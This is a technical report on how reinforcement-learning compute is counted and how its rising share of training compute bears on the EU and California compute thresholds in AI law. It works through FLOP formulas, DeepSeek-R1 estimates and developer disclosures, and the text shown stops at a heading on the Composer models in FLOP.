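# Reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute and the compute thresholds in AI law

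## Training compute and why laws use it as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws impose extra duties on a developer, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's dangers, when a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. Both numbers date from 2023, when developers used almost all training compute for pretraining. Since 2024 they have used a growing share for a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt.

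### From raw text to a working model

A language model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in passages from a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for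 AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. In RL, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt receives a score (the reward), and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For early chatbots, the score came mostly from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert describes a newer kind, RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

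Fixing a software bug is a typical task of this newer kind. *CWM* (2025) describes how Meta trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, on about 12,600 such tasks. Each task gives the model a written bug report and a real software project as it was before its programmers fixed the bug. The model can run commands and create or edit files. It might read the code, reproduce the bug, change a line, run some tests, read the error message and try again, for up to 128 turns, before submitting its fix. The whole attempt is one rollout.

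A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. If all of them pass, the reward is 1. If any fails, the program compares the repair with the human programmers' repair and gives 0 if the two are similar enough and −1 if they are not. The model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and the training program compares each reward with the average of the eight. Suppose two attempts earn 1, three earn 0 and three earn −1. The average is −0.125, so the attempts that earned 1 are 1.125 above it, those that earned 0 are 0.125 above it and those that earned −1 are 0.875 below it. The training program makes the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely, in proportion to that margin, and the tokens in the below-average attempts less likely. (Meta weights the average by length, because long attempts fail more often.) If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none differs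 from the average, so the program skips them, even though generating them has already used compute.

A single RL rollout can run to 131,000 tokens and give the model only one number to learn from, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. RL is therefore an inefficient way to teach a model anything it could learn by copying. It fails altogether if the model never succeeds, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so supervised fine-tuning comes first. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) found that its starting model rarely got far enough through a long task to earn a pass/fail reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 attempts by a stronger model, keeping only those that scored above 0.9, and then replaced pass/fail with partial credit for each criterion met. Meta's model similarly resolved hardly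 any bugs at first, because it made formatting errors in its commands. Meta ran RL on an early version, collected the successful rollouts, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the cycle. Over successive rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, rose from 30% to 37% to 43%.

So the stages do not always run in sequence. Meta spent compute on RL to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses fine-tuning and RL to train copies of one base model separately for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then combines their abilities through distillation, which means training a single model on the outputs of these specialists. Anyone adding up the compute behind the final model must decide whether to include the compute used to train the specialists.

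### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) For next-token training a short formula gives the total:

C = 6PD

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave this approximation early on, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same factor in its estimates.

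For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Training runs usually achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak, a fraction known as utilisation. At 40%, one A100 would need about 11 days to train the model. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation.

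The formula leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute per token as the text gets longer. This matters little for ordinary pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one, a gap of about 6%. They warn that the simple formula would no longer be adequate if developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, a length that RL rollouts can reach.

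The formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's programming model's pretraining on 8 trillion tokens and continued pretraining on another 5 trillion, much of it code. Supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens adds about 1.9 × 10^22, less than 1% of that. The formula cannot be applied in the same way to the RL stage, because the model also has to generate the text it learns from.

Nearly every large model whose design is public is a mixture-of-experts model, which requires one more adjustment to the formula. The developer divides most of the model's parameters into blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. P should count only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, because the others require no operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens.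 The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters. Using all 1.6 trillion would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times as much and above both legal thresholds.

The correct figure is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Post-training compute equal to about 3% of pretraining would push the total over the threshold, as would a 3% error in the formula. For a model this close, whether it crosses the threshold depends on details of how compute is counted. Those details hardly mattered when a developer's next model used several times the compute of the last.

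### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Tests of dangerous ability would be a more direct measure, but they require a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until people start using the model. Training compute is known earlier because large runs occupy thousands of chips for months, so developers plan and budget for P and D in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins that a model will pass a threshold.

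Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope without a separate exemption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover chip rental for the main training run, at a price the paper calls optimistic, but not staff or experiments. A fixed threshold protects small developers less over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling roughly every two years. Spending on compute also leaves records that a regulator can use, since a company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design.

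A legal threshold based on compute makes sense only if compute is related to what a model can do. That link comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting the next token fall steadily as developers use more parameters, data and compute. Better prediction has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls scaling laws the "bedrock" of compute thresholds. The link also makes the threshold hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability each year, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress and a reason to revise the threshold from time to time.

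Both thresholds made sense given the models of their time. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU with an officially reported total above 10^25, Inflection-2, while outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. The EU threshold was thus within the range of the leading models. No model had a reported total above 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was aimed at future models. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, but California's current law uses the same number, as did a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

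Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore propose using the threshold as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny, and do not argue that a model above it is dangerous. Under their proposal, a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be able to drop precautions it took at the start. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires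 the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks, and identifies them by a threshold of 45 million monthly users.

Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a filter than flagging a harmless one. Flagging a harmless model only makes the developer spend money on tests, whereas a dangerous model that is missed may never get a closer look unless someone notices it another way. The case for a crude measure therefore depends on its rarely missing the most capable models, which depends in turn on what compute is counted.

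Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, advice that quickly became dated. They argued that the scaling laws described pretraining, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version of a model would be a heavy burden for little gain. Later training also used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pretraining and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they doubted that it would let a model catch up with others pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute, and thought a regulator could allow for such gains by setting the threshold somewhat lower. They foresaw that pretraining might come to matter less for a model's final abilities, but expected any such change to be gradual.

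That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the argument from size holds only while post-training stays small. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. They pointed to models that reason at length before answering, training data written by other models, and methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. They now proposed counting by default all computation that contributes directly to changes in a model's parameters, including RL.

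RL also makes it harder to decide who should carry the duties, because a company can run it on a base model that someone else pretrained and published. The thresholds are based on the assumptions that the most capable models have the largest pretraining runs and that whoever paid for the run is the developer to watch. Does a threshold calibrated on pretraining still identify the right models and developers when much of the gain in capability comes from RL?

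## Counting the compute of a reinforcement-learning run

Some of the text a model generates during RL is never used for training. Counting RL compute therefore requires tracking the tokens the model generates separately from the tokens it trains on, then adding the compute used by any other models that ran alongside it.

### One training step

DeepSeek has published most of the settings for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it made by running RL directly on its base model DeepSeek-V3. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through several further stages.) According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, making 512 rollouts per step. The limit on each rollout's length was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536.

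A step begins with generation, in which chips holding a copy of the model produce the answers one token at a time. R1-Zero only had to generate text, but a model that is learning to use tools stops partway through a rollout and waits for a result. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a question about Zürich's population density. The model writes a search query for the population and reads the result, does the same for the area, then writes a line of Python to divide the population by the area. The tools mostly run on servers without AI chips, but the model still has to process every token they return.

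The next step is to score the answers. For R1-Zero, a program checked each one, which takes time but almost no operations on AI chips. Where no program can check the answer, a second neural network, the reward model, scores it. Many developers also run the finished text through a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model in training, and penalise the new version for diverging too far from it. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero and replaced the frozen copy every 400 steps.

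Many training programs then discard some rollouts, as Meta's does when all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward. In the last stage, the program runs the remaining rollouts through the model again, calculates how each parameter should change and updates the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, and trained on each answer once. It continued for 10,400 steps.

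### From tokens to operations

Generating a token takes one forward pass through the model, at about two operations per parameter, or 2P. Training on that token takes about 6P, as in pretraining. The software that generates text quickly does not keep the intermediate results needed to calculate parameter changes, so the training software has to repeat the forward pass (2P) before it can work backward (4P). If the program trains on every rollout exactly once, the total is

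C = 2PT + 6PT = 8PT

where T is the number of tokens in all the rollouts and P again counts only active parameters.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this count to compare training methods on a model of about 7 billion parameters. A 3,000-token rollout takes 4.2 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and 1.26 × 10^14 FLOP to train on. With eight rollouts per question, 128 questions per step and 500 steps, the total is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Some of the methods also train on solutions that a stronger model generated in advance. These solutions take only the 6P FLOP per token for training, because the model being trained does not generate them.

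Some published totals omit generation. *Planner-R1* (2025) reconstructs its FLOP figure from a training program's logs, which recorded chip performance only during parameter updates, so its total excludes both generation and the reference model. Where a run uses 8P FLOP per token in total, a figure that counts only updates is a quarter too low.

The simple formula of 8P per token is wrong when some rollouts are discarded, because each discarded token takes 2P to generate but none of the 6P for training. If u is the fraction of generated tokens used in the update, the run takes 2P + 6Pu per generated token, or 6P + 2P/u per trained token. If three-quarters of the tokens are discarded, u is 0.25, and the run takes 3.5P per generated token or 14P per trained token. In that case, multiplying 8P by the number of generated tokens would more than double the true compute, while multiplying it by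 the number of trained tokens would miss over 40% of it. An outsider who has a token count but doesn't know whether it covers generated or trained tokens can make either mistake.

The discarded fraction can be large when models work with tools. In *ROSE* (2026), a training program kept generating until it had enough useful rollouts, and in one step it produced 5.7 times the number the user had asked for. If the rollouts were similar in length, that step used about 17P FLOP per token trained on. To reduce generation, *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses a small model that predicts from the early part of a rollout whether it will succeed. Using these predictions to stop rollouts early cut training FLOP by up to 47% on a set of customer-service tasks, with about the same final performance.

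Hard problems also take more compute to generate solutions for, because the model needs more attempts to get one right. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) estimates the compute needed to collect one correct solution as 2PRD, where D is the solution's length in tokens and R is the number of attempts needed. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, generation takes about 200PD, compared with 6PD to train on the solution once. Training on the same rollouts more than once raises training's share of the compute. Each extra pass adds 6P per token and requires no new generation, so two passes take 14P per token, including 2P for the original generation.

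### Other models, tool outputs and long rollouts

A reference model the same size as the model in training adds a forward pass, or 2P, for each token. Both *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *sGPO* (2026) therefore give 10P as the compute per token with a reference model, and the first gives 8P without one. Some older RL methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts how well a rollout will turn out. A critic as large as the main model would add roughly another 6P.

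A learned reward model can use more compute than generating the text it scores. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several kinds of reward. With simple rules as the reward, parameter updates took about 72% of the compute in the best runs, close to the 75% that the 8P formula implies. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores each step of the reasoning, the updates' share fell to about 44%. The share fell because, at two operations per parameter, the reward model needs 14 billion operations to process a token that the smaller model generated with 6 billion.

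Tool outputs raise T. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so reading a 5,000-token web page takes about as much compute as generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning. A badly designed system can also process the same text repeatedly. Suppose a rollout has ten turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. If the software stores its intermediate results between turns, the model processes 10,000 tokens during generation. If the model has to reprocess the whole history at every turn, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. *ROSE* found that storing these results increased generation speed by up to 3.4 times when chips were scarce.

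Long rollouts also increase the compute used by attention, which the 8P formula leaves out. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, a January 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates how much preceding text it takes for attention to use as much compute as the rest of the model. The figure is about 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B and about 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose attention design saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Because attention compute grows steadily with length, it would roughly double the average compute per token of a 100,000-token rollout on the Llama model, from 8P to 16P. Gill and colleagues put the usual length of an agent's rollout at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, so for this kind of training 8PT is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

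### DeepSeek-R1 by token count

Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of RL compute in the month DeepSeek released R1. It took about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's charts. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many questions and answers went into each step, so Epoch AI used the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens.

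DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. The estimated RL compute is therefore

8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, for which 6PD gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On these estimates, RL compute was about 18% of pretraining compute, or 15% of the two together. Counting only the update passes lowers the RL estimate to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and adding the reference model raises it to 7.4 × 10^23. Epoch AI also used a multiplier of 8, but it counted 4 for generation, because DeepSeek's attention is compute-intensive, and 4 for the backward pass, and left out the second forward pass.

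The token count was the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI said at the time that its largest uncertainty was the assumed number of questions and answers. A later Epoch AI article nevertheless repeated the result as about 20% of pretraining compute and used it as a guide to OpenAI's undisclosed RL runs.

DeepSeek supplied the missing numbers in September 2025 in the journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the training cost in a supplement. R1-Zero's RL used 512 rollouts per step, 1/128 of what Epoch AI had assumed, and produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate, and 8PT would give 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At Epoch AI's assumed average of 4,000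 tokens per answer, the total would be 21 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The answers grew longer late in training, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

R1 had more RL after R1-Zero, but DeepSeek reports fewer than half as many chip-hours for that training as for R1-Zero. The 18% figure therefore illustrates the formula reasonably well, but it doesn't describe R1 well.

### Counting from chips and hours

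Compute can also be estimated without any token count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method and give the hardware formula as

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average utilisation.

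DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips for about 198 hours. An H800 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 100% utilisation, the run would have performed 3.6 × 10^23 operations, well below the original estimate of 5.9 × 10^23. Chips run faster in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise this maximum somewhat, but real runs fall far below their maximum. If utilisation was between 5% and 20%, R1-Zero's RL used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

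| Estimate of RL compute for R1-Zero | FLOP | Fraction of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2 trillion tokens, at 8P | 5.9 × 10^23 | 18% |
| The same tokens, update passes only | 4.4 × 10^23 | 14% |
| DeepSeek's rollout count, all at maximum length | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek's rollout count, 4,000 tokens on average | 6.3 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek's chip-hours, 5% to 20% utilisation | 1.8–7.2 × 10^22 | 0.5% to 2.2% |

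The two methods roughly agree when applied to DeepSeek's own numbers, but neither is exact. The token count at 8P ignores attention and the reference model. The hardware count depends on utilisation, which a developer can measure. DeepSeek did not publish a utilisation figure for RL, so outsiders have to assume one.

Even a measured utilisation figure can produce a wrong compute estimate if it covers only part of the run. The logs behind *Planner-R1* recorded utilisation during parameter updates, when the chips are busiest. Applying that figure to the whole run, including generation, would overstate the compute.

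### Why RL leaves chips underused

Chips can process thousands of tokens at once in pretraining because the text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before, so a rollout has to be produced one token at a time. To produce one token for a single rollout, the chip fetches every active parameter from memory and does only about two operations with each. Fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps because one fetch then serves all of them.

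That remedy weakens as the rollouts finish. A few run far longer than the rest, so towards the end of the stage a chip may be fetching the whole model for just a handful of rollouts, while other chips have nothing left to do. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured this idle time at between 17% and 57% of the generation stage, depending on the workload. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one run chips spent about half their total time waiting for the slowest worker. *TIDE* (2026) combined the effects of idle chips and inefficient generation, and concluded that the systems it tested reached 57% to 83% of the best throughput possible on the same hardware. That best throughput is itself well below the chips' peak speed, because memory limits generation.

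Tool use also leaves chips idle. *JigsawRL* (2026) recorded chip activity stopping while a tool ran elsewhere, rising sharply as the model processed the output, and falling as it resumed generating text. Switching the same chips between generation and training wastes more time, because the system has to move one copy of the model out of memory and load another.

Developers can recover part of this loss. Some let training proceed on finished rollouts while other chips continue to generate, and these systems papers each propose a better way to schedule the work. These changes raise U and shorten L, but the FLOP total hardly changes if the number of tokens stays the same.

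*Fast LLM Post-training* reports that generation takes 70% to 80% of the time in typical runs, but it accounts for only a quarter of the operations (2P out of 8P) when the program uses every rollout once. This lowers the average utilisation. For example, if generation takes three-quarters of the time, the updates do three-quarters of the work in the remaining quarter. If they run at 30% utilisation, the average over the whole step is 10%.

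Epoch AI's assumptions are similar. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) converted FLOP into dollars for several Chinese models. They assumed utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, choosing a lower range for RL because it consists largely of generation. Neither range was measured, and the article's appendix gives a different one for RL, 1% to 10%. R1-Zero lends some support to the appendix's range. If its answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the 8P formula implies utilisation of just under 2%, though longer answers or compute-heavy attention would raise that figure.

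An estimate based on chip-hours depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. For an NVIDIA model whose RL took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and got about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10%, the same hours give 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines expect a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%, and an outsider who has to guess the utilisation cannot match that accuracy.

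### Shares in hours, dollars and FLOP

Suppose a developer spends a million H800 chip-hours on pretraining and another million on RL. If utilisation is 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL, the hardware formula gives about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 3.6 × 10^23 for RL. RL is then half of the chip-hours but only a quarter of the FLOP. With pretraining unchanged, RL would need three million chip-hours, or 75% of the total, to make up half of the FLOP.

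Within Denain and Wu's main ranges, the same half of the hours could be anywhere from 12.5% of the FLOP (5% utilisation for RL and 35% for pretraining) to 57% (20% and 15%). The second case is unlikely for a single developer, because RL would have to use the chips more efficiently than pretraining does, but it shows that hours alone are a poor guide to RL's share of the FLOP.

DeepSeek reports that all of R1's additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, including R1-Zero and 5,000 hours spent creating data for supervised fine-tuning. That is about 5.5% of the 2.66 million hours Epoch AI calculated for pretraining. R1-Zero alone used 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining, but probably less than 2% as many FLOP, even if we apply the 8P formula and assume every answer reached the maximum length.

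RL's share of spending matches its share of chip-hours only if every hour costs the same. DeepSeek priced all of its chip-hours at $2, so its total of $294,000 adds no information beyond the hours. Other developers may pay less per hour for RL than for pretraining, because generation, unlike pretraining, does not need one enormous cluster of closely connected chips. Patel and AJ know of at least one lab that generates training data on its customer-serving chips when demand is low. If the developer with two million chip-hours paid half price for the RL hours, RL would be half of its hours, a third of its chip spending and a quarter of its FLOP. Paying for servers to run tools, or for experts to write tasks, would raise RL's share of spending without adding any operations on AI chips.

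A company that says it used half of its training compute for RL could therefore mean any of these three shares. Only the FLOP share can be used directly with a legal threshold. The other two must first be converted with a utilisation figure, which developers seldom publish.

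## What developers have disclosed about reinforcement-learning compute

Until the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The gap was even wider for DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all of post-training, or 0.2% as much. That figure excludes some of the compute behind V3's reasoning ability, which DeepSeek distilled from R1-series models. The 5,000 hours are far too few to include the RL used to train those models, since R1-Zero alone took about 101,000.

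Two years later, some developers report that post-training takes several times as much compute as pretraining. Few of them state a unit, and several combine RL with other kinds of training in their figures.

### OpenAI from o1 to o3

OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1. At the launch it showed a chart plotting both models' scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 has ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly covers RL alone, because an early version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Epoch reasoned that a model with so little compute in total, pretraining included, could hardly have attempted the problems. The tenfold increase in RL compute is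 therefore a good inference, but OpenAI has not explained how it counts compute.

A tenfold increase also doesn't tell us RL's share of total training compute. Suppose o3 had the same base model as o1. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, o3's used 10% as much, or 9% of the total. If o1's used 10%, o3's used as much as pretraining, or half of the total. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hinted that the starting share was small when he wrote in January 2025 that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He may have meant those amounts only as an illustration, and he could only guess at what other companies spent.

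The assumption of a shared base comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training and RL alone. If so, pretraining compute stayed constant over that period, and every increase in RL compute raised RL's share of the total. But they cite no document for the claim and give no RL compute figure for o1, o3 or the GPT-5 series.

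Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. It thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and suitable tasks to expand post-training to GPT-4.5's scale before the August 2025 release. That would limit how much compute GPT-5 used for RL, but not RL's share of the total.

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) cites a FundaAI analysis that put RL and "mid-training", a common name for continued pretraining, at 70% to 80% of OpenAI's training compute in 2025. This is weak evidence about GPT-5 because the figure is secondhand, combines two stages, and may cover all of OpenAI's training rather than any one model.

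### xAI and DeepSeek

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. It gave only this total, with no separate figure for RL. When it announced Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining, with more than ten times the compute of its previous RL. A chart at the launch showed pretraining and RL using about the same amount of compute.

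This was the first time a leading developer had reported using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. xAI did not say whether it was comparing FLOP, chip-hours or something else. If the chip-hours were equal, as in the earlier example, RL would account for only a quarter of the FLOP.

DeepSeek gave a lower figure in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, which reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If "pretraining" there means the 2.664 million chip-hours used for the original V3, then post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, more than fifty times the 5,000 that DeepSeek reported a year earlier. The figure covers all post-training, so RL's share is somewhat smaller. Because DeepSeek expresses the figure as a cost, the share measured in FLOP is probably lower still.

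### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest ratios. It built its first Composer models by further training base models that other companies had pretrained and released openly, so people asked almost immediately how much of the work was Cursor's own.

Cursor released Composer 1 in October 2025 and Composer 1.5 in February 2026, both built on the same base model. Cursor says it scaled RL "by over 20x" between them. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* and Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), the launch post for Composer 1.5 also said that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor did no continued pretraining for Composer 1.5, so nearly all of the post-training compute was presumably RL, which would make RL more than half of the total. No other developer has disclosed a figure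 this close to RL's share alone.

If Composer 1.5's RL used only slightly more compute than pretraining and about twenty times as much as Composer 1's RL, then Composer 1's RL used roughly 5% as much compute as pretraining. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore rose from about 5% to over 100% in four months. Outsiders cannot convert this ratio into FLOP because Cursor did not name the base model.

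Cursor did not name the base of Composer 2 either when it launched the model on March 19, 2026. Users soon found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The next day Moonshot confirmed it in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor would therefore have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. Robinson had reason to stress Cursor's part, because he was answering the complaint that Composer 2 was someone else's model, but the figure does come directly from the developer.

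RL's share of Composer 2's training compute was below three-quarters, because that figure also includes continued pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company began the continued pretraining by training Kimi K2.5 on a large, mostly code dataset, chiefly in passages of 32,000 tokens. It then ran a shorter phase on passages of 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning before starting RL. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, called the amount of continued pretraining "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

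That phrase is too loose to fix the split, but it is possible to see what different readings would imply:

| Continued pretraining, compared with the base's compute | Base | Continued pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| The same | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The supervised fine-tuning is small enough to ignore here. RL used at least as much compute as the base in all three rows, but its share of the total ranges from a quarter to almost two-thirds.

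In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor's researchers tried three amounts of continued pretraining and followed each with an identical RL run. The models that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in RL. Cursor therefore regards continued pretraining partly as preparation for RL, though it is still next-token training.

The RL stage consisted of simulated sessions in Cursor's editor. In each rollout, the model read and edited files, ran commands and searched the code, often over about 50 turns. When its context window filled up, it wrote a summary of its progress and continued from that. Cassano says this let rollouts reach millions of tokens, although the model can handle only 200,000 at a time. The final reward applied to every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

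Much of this work ran outside the main training cluster. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. When customer demand was low, Cursor also used chips that normally served Composer 1.5. Cassano says that with efficient software, generation should need about a third as many chips as training, because training on a token takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes. The standard formula gives the same ratio, 2P to 6P. At that ratio, someone who checked only the records of Cursor's training cluster would miss about a quarter of the RL compute. Robinson did not specify in his statement whether his figure includes the chips at Fireworks.

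Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", with Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 accounting for the rest. This self-reported figure, too, combines RL with other training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes new methods for both continued pretraining and RL.

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, so Cursor's shares of their training compute can be compared. If the checkpoint took 1 unit of compute, Cursor added 3 units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5, bringing the totals to 4 and about 6.7. Cursor's own training compute thus grew by a factor of about 1.9. Over the same two months, the number of synthetic tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a program, grew by a factor of 25, so task counts are evidently a poor guide to compute.

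#### The Composer models in FLOP

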